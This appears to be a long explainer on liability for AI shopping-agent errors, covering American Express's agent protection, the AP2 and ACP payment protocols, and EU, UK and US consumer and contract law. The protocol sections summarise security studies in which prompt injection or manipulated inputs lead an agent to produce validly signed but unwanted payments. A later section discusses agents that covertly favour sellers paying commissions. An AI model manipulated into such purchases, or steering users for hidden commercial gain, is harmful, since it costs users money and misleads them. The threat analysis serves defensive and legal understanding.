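American Express can refuse a claim that is fraudulent or where the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It is easy to check whether a flight was in the requested week and cost less than $400, but harder to check whether a hotel is near the beach. The family in Wagman's example, whose hotel was 40 minutes away, might therefore have trouble proving their case. The Nilson Report (2026), a payments newsletter, lists errors that should be easier to prove, such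 as the wrong size, colour or merchant.

Under this protection, American Express would compare the purchase with what the customer asked for, whereas a chargeback for goods "not as described" depends on whether what arrived matches what the seller promised. In the flight and appliance cases, the error is a mismatch between the purchase and the customer's request.

It is unclear whether the protection is available yet. In November 2026, Kiplinger's guide described it as current, but American Express uses the words "in the future" in its outline terms and promises full conditions later. It also reserves the right to change the terms at any time. In April, the specifications for registering agents and sharing basket contents were still under development.

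Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the developer kit. The card's usual protections apply to purchases through the wallet, but they may not include Agent Purchase Protection, so a customer should read the full terms before relying on it.

### Does it cover a purchase the user approved?

The outline terms don't exclude purchases that the user approved at checkout. Whether they cover such a purchase depends on which approval American Express treats as the authenticated intent.

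Suppose the user authenticates a request for a flight in the second week of June, but the agent prepares a ticket for the third week and the user approves it without noticing. The purchase deviates from the authenticated request, so the user has a good claim under the outline terms. If the ticket is non-refundable, the user need not return it, because the terms require a return only where one is possible. For the coffee machine, the user would have to start a return first. If the shop refunded the price, the remaining claim might cover only the postage.

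Now suppose the user discusses the flight with the agent but authenticates nothing until the final screen. The only intent the user has authenticated is then the order for the third week, and the ticket matches that order. The claim fails even though the conversation proves that the agent made a mistake.

The wording slightly favours the user. American Express describes customers managing "active purchase intents" in its app, which suggests that an intent exists before the agent chooses anything. The Nilson Report likewise describes approving the payment as a second action by the cardholder. But it predicts errors of intent once purchases become fully autonomous, which suggests that this approval is supposed to catch them.

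In October, *Achats par IA* (2026), from the technology site Begeek, described another American Express system, the Intent Intelligence Framework, meant to check each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays. If the system works as intended and has a record of the right week, it could catch the wrong one while the user can still change it.

A ChatGPT Wallet user's position looks weak. Apetrei describes the user checking and confirming the final basket before each purchase, and that may be the only step the user authenticates. Unless the wallet also sends American Express an earlier, authenticated request, the protection probably wouldn't cover a wrong ticket the user had expressly approved. The protection would be more useful for standing instructions, where the user makes the request in advance and gives no later approval that could conflict with it.

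### Who funds the protection

The outline terms don't specify who ultimately pays for a covered error. American Express bears the loss if it reimburses the customer and has no claim against anyone else. The seller delivered what the agent ordered, so an ordinary chargeback would be hard to justify. American Express could try to recover the money from the agent provider through the contract for its developer kit, but the outline terms don't cover that.

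The company presents the cost of covering agents' mistakes as a business investment. When Fortune (2026) asked Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, how much it would be, he gave no figure but argued that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring more transactions to the network. A spokesperson added that verified agents and authenticated customers should reduce disputes and chargebacks.

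That reasoning works for American Express as long as errors stay rare or purchases stay small. If expensive mistakes became more common, American Express would have a reason to tighten the terms or seek the money from the companies whose agents made the mistakes. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

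## What do agent payment protocols prove about an approval?

A user whose agent booked a flight for the wrong week may have only a chat log to show what they asked for, and the agent provider usually holds it. Agent payment protocols, such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google announced in September 2025, also create signed records. AP2's records can show which purchase the user approved, down to the date of the flight. They can't show that the user wanted that purchase, and the protocol has no rule on who bears the loss if the user didn't.

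More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The launch version had an intent mandate for the user's request and a cart mandate for the final basket. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate instead. Further work on it will take place in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

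A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

### Who does what

AP2 divides the work among five roles. In the flight case they might look like this:

| Role | Who might fill it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The agent provider's software | Finds the flight, assembles the order and drafts the mandates |
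| Trusted surface | A screen in the agent provider's app, a wallet or a bank's app | Shows the order to the user and obtains consent before anyone signs |
| Merchant | The airline | Signs the order it is offering and checks the checkout mandate |
| Credential provider | A digital wallet | Checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The airline's payment company | Checks that the token belongs to this order and processes the payment |

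The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language-model agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and all checks on mandates must run in ordinary, predictable code.

An agent provider could also supply the approval screen and the payment credentials, and would then hold much of the evidence about its own agent's mistake.

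### How the payment is tied to the basket

The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the payment method, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and, if one is involved, the card network. This split protects privacy because the payment firms don't need to see the basket.

A hash links the two. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a document, and changing a single character of the document produces a different one. The airline signs the order first, and then both mandates must contain the same value:

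hash in the checkout mandate = hash in the payment mandate = H(order signed by the airline)

H is normally SHA-256, a standard hash function. If someone tried to use the payment mandate for a different ticket, even one from the same airline at the same €420, the hashes wouldn't match and the processor should refuse the payment.

This link is tighter than the dynamic linking that EU law requires, which covers only the amount and the payee. The hash also depends on details such as the flight's dates or the coffee machine's model number, provided the seller includes them in the signed order. But if the order is for the wrong week, both mandates will still contain its hash.

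The signed order can also include the seller's terms. A sample order in the AP2 documentation contains a 30-day return policy next to the price. A seller that signed such an order could hardly deny later that it had offered returns.

### When the user approves the final order

With the user present, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The user asks for a flight, and the agent assembles an order with the airline.
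2. The airline signs the order and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the order and the payment to the user, who approves with a fingerprint or similar check.
5. The trusted surface signs the mandates or has them signed. They are called closed mandates, because each applies to a single order.
6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a token.
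7. The airline compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, then starts the payment.
8. The processor checks that the payment mandate and the token belong to that order.
9. The airline issues a signed checkout receipt with an order number, and the processor issues a signed payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

It matters whose key signs in step 5, and AP2 allows two models. In one, the user holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the other, the agent provider signs with its own key after the user consents on the provider's screen.

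A mandate from the second model is the agent provider's statement that the user approved. It may well be true, and a seller that trusts the provider can rely on it. But in a dispute between the user and the provider, it is one party's record of what the other did, so the user can fairly ask for more evidence.

### When the user sets limits in advance

For a standing instruction, the user approves open mandates, which contain limits instead of one finished order. The agent must first restate its interpretation of what to buy, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.

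When the agent finds a suitable order, it writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key. It then presents the open and closed mandates together. The seller checks the order against the limits in the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against those in the open payment mandate. A €420 charge fails if the open payment mandate sets a maximum of €400.

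The built-in limits on a payment cover its amount, the total budget, the payees, the payment methods, how often the agent may buy and when the money may move. For a budget, the rule is:

new payment + all earlier payments under the mandate ≤ budget

If the user allows €400 for groceries and the agent has spent €370, an order for €40 fails. This works only if somebody keeps a running total.

The limits on a basket cover the permitted sellers and the acceptable items. Suppose the user wants one coffee machine, in black or silver, and one box of filters. The specification suggests checking the order as a maximum-flow problem, which finds the largest number of units that can pass through a network of links. Each requirement can send out as many units as the user wants, each item in the basket can receive as many as the agent ordered, and links connect each requirement to the items that satisfy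 it. The order passes only if:

maximum flow = total quantity required = total quantity in the basket

A basket with a black machine and a box of filters gives 2 = 2 = 2. A basket with a black machine and a silver machine also has two items, but the flow is only 1, because the user asked for one machine and nothing in the basket meets the filter requirement. The seller must reject that order.

A seller that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. The seller can then ask for the user to return and approve the final order, which turns the purchase into one with the user present.

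| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One finished order and its payment | Limits on a later order |
| Key that signs the closed mandates | The user's or the agent provider's | The agent's |
| Who compares the order with the request | The user, on the screen | The seller and the credential provider, against the limits |
| Signed record of the request | None required | The limits in the open mandates |

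In the appliance case, the last row means that a user who sets limits and leaves may have better evidence of the agent's mistake than one who stays to approve the order. If the open mandate lists the right model and the agent orders another, the seller should reject the order. If it doesn't, the two mandates will visibly differ.

### The wrong week, with valid signatures

Suppose the user asks for a flight in the second week of June and the agent prepares a €420 ticket for the third week. The airline signs an order for the third week, the trusted surface shows it correctly, and the user approves without noticing. The user later disputes the charge, and an investigator follows the checks in the AP2 specification:

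1. The checkout mandate is valid.
2. The hash computed afresh from the airline's order matches the one in the mandate.
3. The checkout receipt refers to that mandate.
4. The payment mandate is valid and belongs to the same order.
5. The payment receipt refers to that payment mandate.

Every check succeeds. Nobody forged, altered or swapped anything, and the record is good evidence that the user approved a flight in the third week. The request for the second week is in the conversation, which neither mandate includes.

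At launch, according to PYMNTS, the agent recorded the user's request in a mandate even when the user was present. Now, when the user is present, the process goes straight to the final order. This keeps more of the conversation private, but it also removes the record of the original request, which a user who approved a mistaken transaction would most want to have.

Suppose the user sets a €400 maximum and leaves. The credential provider must refuse to release a token for the €420 ticket, so the user loses nothing. A €390 ticket for the third week passes, because the built-in limits can restrict the payment date but not the travel date.

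Developers may add their own limits, so an agent provider and an airline could agree on one for travel dates. The existing limit on items could also work if the airline gave every dated flight its own item number and the agent listed the acceptable flights in advance. Either way, a signed record would include the second week, strengthening the user's argument that the date was part of their consent.

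But the agent also drafts the open mandates. If it has already misread the week, it will write the third week into the limits, and the user may approve that screen as quickly as any other. The airline would then correctly find that a ticket for the third week is within the limits.

AP2's documentation presents "verifiable intent" as its answer to agent errors. That is fair for errors that occur after the user signs, such as a changed basket or a broken spending cap, but it overstates what a signature can do about earlier errors, because a signature shows what the user accepted, not what they had in mind. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well sellers' websites serve agents, makes a similar distinction for sellers. It says a seller's signature on an offer gives "non-repudiation, not truth", meaning the seller can't deny making the offer,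 but the offer may still be false.

### Who can use the record in a dispute

The parties hold different pieces of the evidence. The agent or the seller may be able to supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the card network or the processor may be able to supply the payment mandate and its receipt. The specification doesn't list the user as a source of any of these records, so the user would probably have to ask the agent provider for them.

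An issuer that gets only the payment mandate sees €420, the airline and a hash. To learn which week the ticket was for, it needs the checkout mandate from the seller or the agent. AP2 suggests that the hash could serve as the reference number for requesting that mandate, but the current version has no automatic way to make the request.

It also sets no period for keeping the records. A user in the EU can report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months after the debit. By then, an agent provider may have deleted the mandates, unless a contract or another law requires it to keep them.

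If the records survive, they can help different parties:

| What the record contains | Who it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An approved order for the third week | Airline and issuer | It shows that the user accepted that flight |
| Limits that name the second week and an order for the third | User | The agent broke its instructions and the airline should have rejected the order |
| A €400 maximum and a receipt for €420 | User | The credential provider released a token that it should have refused |
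| A signed order that describes the fare as refundable | User | The airline offered that term |
| A signed order that describes the fare as non-refundable | Airline | It sent the term, even if the screen left it out |
| Two payment receipts that refer to one closed mandate | User | The second payment had no approval of its own |

In the situation in the fifth row, the user would still have a complaint against whoever ran the screen.

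The specification does not determine who pays. It states what a credential provider "must" check but sets no financial penalty for failing to do so. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks develop principles on liability. The documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of the dispute. In the flight case, that comparison favours the airline.

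AP2 can work as an extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for checkout between sellers and agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business" and the payment mandate as proof that "protects funds". A mandate can protect the user's money from an altered order or a payment over the limit, but not from a properly signed order for the wrong coffee machine.

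Many purchases will have no mandates, because mandates exist only when both the seller and the agent's platform have declared support for them. Under AP2's guidance, sellers in Google's AI Mode and Gemini should use UCP, and add the mandates if they plan to let agents buy when the user is absent. When a shopper taps to approve a coffee machine there today, there may be no signed mandate.

Without an agent payment protocol, the evidence can be weak. In September 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined the websites of an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service, stopping before checkout. None of the four provided an offer signed by the seller. The only record of the displayed terms was the agent's own. The researchers place that record in their weakest class of evidence because it shows only what the agent reports having seen.

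### What the other protocols record

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) comes from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to coordinate an agent's checkout through the seller's existing payment system. The seller keeps the authoritative record of the checkout. The payment token is valid only for a particular amount, currency, seller and checkout session, and it expires.

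These limits can help prove that a token was used in the session it was issued for. In the flight case, the token would be limited to €420, the airline and the session in which the agent chose the wrong week, so it would still be valid for the mistaken purchase. The seller would hold the main record of that session, and the user would again depend on the agent provider for a record of the original request. Jiang and colleagues' description of ACP contains no rule for dividing a loss.

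Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses a different problem by letting a seller recognise a verified agent. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents often act indistinguishably from the people they represent, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Because the seller checks the agent, the seller is the natural party to ask for a record of the check. Proof that a verified agent placed the order would help a seller accused of accepting an order from a malicious bot, but it wouldn't show which week the user had asked for.

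Mastercard has a record of what the shopper authorised, which is more relevant to the question in the flight case. It would show the agent's mistake only if the user approved the record before the search rather than at the final screen, a condition that also applies to American Express's protection for agent errors. The user or the issuer would also need to be able to get a copy of the record.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms give strong evidence of the facts they sign, but don't show that the basket matched the person's request. For a Visa or Mastercard payment, the network's ordinary dispute rules still determine who bears the loss.

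### Where the guarantees failed in testing

Three research groups examined these protocols in 2026. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. Their main finding is that a mandate can have a valid signature and still not reflect what the user wanted if someone first manipulated the information the agent relied on.

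Jiang and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of permitted steps that would break a stated security rule. They checked 86 cases across AP2, ACP and two protocols for machine payments. Of these, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new problems, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP. For each new problem, they added the missing rule to their model and confirmed that the problem no longer occurred.

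*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, examines AP2 before version 0.2. It simulates what happens when agents retry payments or run many tasks at once.

The failures matter to a dispute because each one removes a particular inference that a bank or seller would otherwise draw from the record.

Aviv and colleagues list as one threat a screen whose summary differs from the data in the mandate. In that case, a valid signature would prove what the mandate contained but not what the user saw.

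A valid signature shows that the signing key was used, but not who used it. Someone else who gains control of the key can produce a mathematically valid signature, so the bank would need other evidence to connect the signature to the user.

An approval record may not prove that a payment was for a particular order and seller. Jiang and colleagues found that AP2's sample software could accept the wrong seller when the sellers' identifiers were missing. It could also skip the comparison with the final order if the program calling it didn't request one. In ACP, the record of a successful authentication didn't have to identify the checkout it belonged to. A seller could use such a record to show that the user had passed a check, but not that the check was for the coffee machine.

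**One approval led to one payment.** In the simulation by Lan and colleagues, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attempts to reuse a mandate or apply it in the wrong setting. Their own verifier, which accepts each mandate once and only for its intended purpose, stopped all of them. It added about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions per second.

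Version 0.2 improves on this. Unless the user has allowed repeat purchases, an agent may not present a second order under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. An agent that loses the confirmation for one coffee machine should wait instead of ordering another. But the rule relies heavily on the agent's own software, because credential providers and networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. A user who receives two machines can still argue that a valid mandate for the second charge doesn't prove they approved a second purchase.

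The record of an approval may be unusable by the time of a dispute, or may not name the right company. Aviv and colleagues point out that privacy rules may require a firm to delete records needed in a later dispute, and that old signatures can become impossible to check after a firm replaces its keys. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, so a user with a complaint about a coffee machine can't tell from the record which shop supplied it.

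These results come from models, simulations and test systems. Jiang and colleagues say their count does not represent demonstrated weaknesses in live services, and companies may add checks that the specifications leave out. The studies are a good reason not to treat a valid mandate as conclusive, but citing them is not enough for a user to overturn a mandate. The user would need some sign that the failure affected their own payment, such as a mismatch between a screenshot and the signed order. The agent provider, the seller and the payment firms hold most of the logs that could confirm it.

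## Can the user recover the money from the seller or the agent's provider?

A user in the EU or the UK can usually return the coffee machine and recover the price, because consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. That right doesn't cover plane tickets, so the user with the wrong ticket would have to show that the way the airline took the order was flawed, that the mistake is of a kind the law recognises, or that the agent provider supplied a defective service.

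### Returning the coffee machine

The EU right comes from the Consumer Rights Directive, which appears in its current form in EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011). For the coffee machine it works like this:

1. The 14 days start when the user receives the machine.
2. Within that time the user tells the shop clearly that they are withdrawing. An email is enough.
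3. The user sends the machine back within 14 days of that message.
4. The shop refunds the €420 and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of the message, though it may wait until it has the machine or proof of posting.

The user doesn't have to prove or even mention the agent's mistake. They normally pay the return postage, and they must compensate the shop if they handled the machine more than necessary to test it. If the only loss is €15 in postage, that is all the user has left to claim from the agent provider.

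If a shop fails to tell the consumer about this right, the consumer has up to 12 more months to use it. That could matter when the shop sends the notice to the agent's server and the agent never displays it. The Directive requires the shop to inform "the consumer" and to prove that it did. The European Law Institute, an association of European lawyers, takes the view in its December 2023 *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* that these duties continue unchanged when a consumer uses a digital assistant. A shop can protect itself by putting the notice in its confirmation email, since the extended period then ends 14 days after the user receives the notice.

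Since 19 June 2026, online traders in the EU must also provide a prominent withdrawal function, according to De Smedt's *New EU Rules on Withdrawing from Online Contracts*. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains that the duty covers distance contracts made through an online interface. Where the function belongs is less obvious when the user buys inside an agent's app, but the user can still withdraw by email.

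The UK has a similar 14-day right but does not require the new button. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping, so an American user depends mainly on the shop's returns policy.

### Why the right does not cover the flight

Article 3 of the Directive and regulation 27 of the UK's *Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013* exclude passenger transport from the right to withdraw. Article 16 of the Directive makes further exceptions, including bookings for a specific date. Sellers of such bookings set capacity aside for the customer and may be unable to sell it again.

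| Purchase by the agent | 14-day right in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Standard coffee machine | Yes |
| Coffee machine engraved with the user's name | No, because it is personalised |
| Plane or train ticket | No |
| Hotel room or rental car for particular dates | No |
| Concert ticket for a particular evening | No |

Wagman's family with the badly placed hotel therefore can't withdraw from either the flight or the hotel booking. If the agent bought them together as a package, a separate EU directive lets the family cancel before departure, but the organiser may charge an appropriate fee.

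American law gives more protection to the flight user who notices the mistake quickly. Under a US Department of Transportation rule, an airline that takes payment at booking must let customers cancel within 24 hours without penalty if they book directly with it at least a week before departure. A user who notices the wrong week an hour after approving the booking could recover the full $420. In Europe the same user depends on the airline's policy, although some airlines refund the airport taxes on an unused ticket.

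### Who pressed the order button?

Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive does apply to flights. It requires the seller to ensure that a consumer who places an online order explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay. If the order involves a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If the seller breaks this rule, "the consumer shall not be bound by the contract or order".

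The EU Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A consumer had booked four hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button that said "complete booking" in German. He didn't turn up, and the hotel claimed €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes clear that the customer must pay. It left the German court to decide whether "booking" ordinarily implies a duty to pay.

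The hotel's claim in that case depended on the wording of the button on Booking.com's website. An airline that sells through an agent is in a similar position. If the user accepted the €420 ticket by tapping "Confirm" or "Approve" on the agent's screen, they could argue that they owe the airline nothing, even though the screen showed the price. A button labelled "Pay €420" would probably defeat that argument. The user's mistake about the week doesn't affect the argument.

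If the user taps "Approve" in a chat and the agent then presses a correctly labelled button on the airline's website, the airline can argue that the agent's click counts as the user's. The European Law Institute's interim report supports that approach in general, because it attributes everything a digital assistant does to the consumer who deploys it. But the Directive requires an acknowledgement from the consumer, and a label that only the agent reads doesn't warn the consumer.

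When the user approved the exact purchase, a court might look past this difficulty if the agent's own screen made the duty to pay unmistakable. A standing instruction is harder to fit to the rule, because the seller must also display the product's main characteristics and total price directly before the consumer orders, when the user may not be looking at a screen. Taken literally, the rule would let consumers escape almost any automated purchase. A court might avoid that result by accepting an acknowledgement the user gave when setting up the instruction, but the wording of Article 8(2) makes that difficult.

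### Goods that do not match their description

Sellers in the EU and the UK must supply goods that match the contract. A UK consumer who receives something else can generally reject it within 30 days for a full refund. An EU consumer must usually accept a repair or replacement first. Neither rule helps the buyer in the appliance case, because the shop sent the model in the order.

The answer could change if the agent passed on more of the request. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, goods must be reasonably fit for any particular purpose that the consumer makes known to the seller before the contract, unless the consumer doesn't rely on the seller's skill or it would be unreasonable to rely on it. EU law has a similar rule, which applies if the seller accepts the purpose. Suppose the agent sends the shop's system a requirement that the machine fit under a 35 cm shelf, and the system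 recommends one that is 40 cm tall. The user then has a claim against the shop that they would not have if the agent had left out the measurement.

### When a purchase by software binds the user

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers contracts made by software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The Act treats the software as the user's tool, so a user can't escape the contract merely by saying the agent made the decision.

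The UNCITRAL (2025) Model Law on Automated Contracting takes a similar approach. UNCITRAL is the UN body that drafts model commercial laws, which have no legal force until a country enacts them. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny this attribution.

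Both texts leave room for the law of mistake, which can release a person from a contract they would otherwise be bound by.

### Does the law of mistake cover an agent's error?

Section 10 of the American Act lets an individual escape a contract after making an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

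The rule applies to someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website and gets no chance to check, but not to the appliance case, where the user's own agent chose the wrong model. Even if overlooking the model number was also a human error, the user would still lose, because the approval screen gave them a chance to correct it. The official comment suggests that sellers use this kind of confirmation screen to avoid the rule.

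Another part of section 10 may help the user more. If the buyer and seller agree to use a security procedure that detects errors, and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. An agent that is asked for one coffee machine and orders a different one makes a similar error. If the user and the shop had agreed to use AP2's signed limits, the user's limits named the right model, and the shop skipped the check, the user would have a good argument for cancelling. The shop could answer that section 10 covers errors in transmission between the parties, but this agent misread its own user's message.

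Where neither rule applies, the Act refers the dispute to the ordinary law of mistake. An American court may release the mistaken party if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously affected the exchange, and either the other side caused it or had reason to know about it, or enforcement would be unconscionable. This relief is unavailable if the mistaken party bore the risk of the mistake, as a user who approves a screen without checking it may well have done. English law is narrower. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the buyer could not enforce a bargain for hare skins because he must have realised that the seller had mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per piece. An airline that receives an ordinary order for the third week of June has no reason to suspect a mistake.

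*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the best-known judgment on mistakes in trades between computers. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its supply of market prices. The exchange's software then forced some customers to trade with B2C2, whose program was offering a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

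The court ruled for B2C2 by a majority. It held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the court should ask what their programmer knew or believed from when the program was written until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

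That second point counts against the flight user, whose mistake can also be described as a misplaced belief that the software had done its job. The first point is harder to apply to a shopping agent, because its programmer can't foresee each purchase, whereas a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have released the mistaken side from the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Even on his approach, a €420 ticket at the normal fare would not look like an error.

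Of these rules, only the UNCITRAL Model Law has a provision written for unexpected actions by the user's own system. Under Article 8, which countries can leave out, the other party may not rely on an action by the system if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

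UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law extends this to programming errors and interference by third parties, so it could cover a prompt injection. Most shoppers would struggle to meet the second condition. The rule would protect a user whose agent ordered 400 coffee machines for a home address, but a seller has no reason to suspect an order for one machine of the wrong model. With exact approval, the first condition is also hard to meet, because it is hard to call a purchase unexpected when the user saw it on a screen and accepted it.

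Some European countries treat mistaken buyers more generously than these rules do. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code, a person who was mistaken about the content of their own declaration can rescind it even if the other side suspected nothing. A German user who believed they were accepting a flight in the second week of June might qualify, but one who tapped without forming any belief about the date probably would not. The user must act without undue delay and compensate the other side for losses it suffered by relying on the contract. If the airline can resell the seat, the user may recover most of the €420, but if it turned away another customer, the compensation could use up the whole refund.

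### What the agent provider owes the user

A user who can't recover the money from the seller still has a contract with the agent's provider. According to the European Law Institute's interim report, if a digital assistant makes a decision outside the range its creators anticipated, the user remains bound to the seller. But the assistant then doesn't conform to the contract under which it was supplied, and its provider is liable for that failure.

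An agent that confuses two model numbers has made a more ordinary mistake, and its provider may argue that occasional errors are normal for this kind of software. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires a service to perform as the contract promises and as consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the provider's public statements. A provider that advertises an agent for booking travel will therefore find it difficult to argue that customers should expect it to book the wrong week.

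The standard remedies are poorly suited to the loss. The provider must fix the service, and if that fails, the user can claim a price reduction or end the contract. For someone paying €20 a month, even a full refund of the month's fee leaves €400 of the ticket price uncovered. To recover the rest, the user must claim damages, which the directive leaves to national law.

Coyle expects many UK disputes to follow the same course, with repair, repeat performance or a price reduction under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, but thinks these remedies are often inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases. The Act also preserves a claim for damages, which the flight user should bring.

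It isn't settled whether a shopping agent counts as a service or as digital content. If it is a service, section 49 requires the provider to use reasonable care and skill. A single error doesn't prove carelessness, so the user would have a stronger case by identifying a precaution that the provider left out. In the flight case, the provider's systems held both the request for the second week and the order for the third, so they could have compared the two and displayed a warning. If such a check was inexpensive and reliable, its absence is good evidence of a lack of care. If the agent is digital content, the Act requires satisfactory quality, and the user doesn't have to prove fault.

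Here, unlike in a claim against the bank, it can matter how carefully the user read the approval screen. The provider may argue that the user caused the loss by approving the wrong dates. Where the provider's duty is one of reasonable care, an English court can in some cases reduce the damages to reflect the user's own share of the fault. If the court put that share at 40%, the award would be:

€420 × (1 − 0.40) = €252

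The appliance user would get much less, because the law doesn't compensate losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided, and this user could have returned the machine.

### Misleading claims and hidden preferences

A provider can also be liable for what its software tells the user. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If an agent's summary described a non-refundable fare as refundable, a court could likewise treat the statement as the provider's. But in the flight example the agent's summary was accurate, so the user would have to rely on earlier statements, such as advertising.

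Some agents may favour sellers that pay the provider. Coyle argues that calling an agent neutral can mislead customers when commercial incentives influence its choices, even if nobody was dishonest. A provider could commit fraud by knowingly deploying a system that favours higher revenue and presenting its choices as carrying out the customer's request, though she expects such cases to be rare. According to the European Law Institute's interim report, advertising an agent as independent while it steers users to the sellers that pay the highest commission would probably be a misleading practice under EU law. Consumers harmed by a misleading practice have a right to compensation.

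The user still has to show that the preference caused the loss. If the agent chose a shop that charged €420 for a machine available elsewhere at €380, the hidden preference cost the user €40. But it didn't cause the agent to buy a ticket for the wrong week, unless the agent picked that week because the ticket paid a higher commission.

Providers may also have disclosure duties. The Consumer Rights Directive defines an online marketplace as software, operated by or for a trader, through which consumers can conclude distance contracts with others. An app in which users buy from many shops arguably meets that definition. Its provider would then have to disclose the main factors that determine how offers are ranked, and how the provider and the seller divide their obligations to the buyer.

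### What the providers' terms say

Providers use their terms of service to limit these claims. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 excluded indirect losses, sent most disputes to arbitration, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months. In its 2025 US consumer terms, Anthropic set a similar cap based on six months of payments. It also made users responsible for the actions its services took for them, and warned them not to rely on those actions without checking them. Neither company's terms had a specific rule for mistaken orders.

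For a user paying $20 a month, the caps work out as follows:

OpenAI: 12 × $20 = $240

Anthropic: 6 × $20 = $120

Neither covers a $420 ticket. A subscriber who had paid OpenAI $200 a month for a year would have a cap of $2,400, so the exclusion of indirect losses would matter more than the cap. These versions of the terms predate the payment products of late 2026, and a claim depends on the terms that bound the user on the day of the purchase.

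European consumers have more protection against such terms than Americans. Under EU law, a term that the consumer did not negotiate doesn't bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their detriment. In the UK, a provider can't exclude its duty of reasonable care towards a consumer, or cap its liability so low that the consumer can't recover the price of the service. A cap equal to the subscription fee could be high enough, but it must also be fair. A court might well find it unfair for a company to invite customers to spend hundreds of euros through its agent and then limit its liability for careless errors to the price of the subscription.

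### Why product liability does not cover the ticket

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Coyle notes that the directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in certain circumstances. That would help a consumer who can't examine how an agent works.

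The Directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The €420 lost on the wrong ticket is none of these. Lawyers call it pure economic loss. Product liability developed to deal with dangerous products, and the law has mostly left disappointing purchases to contract.

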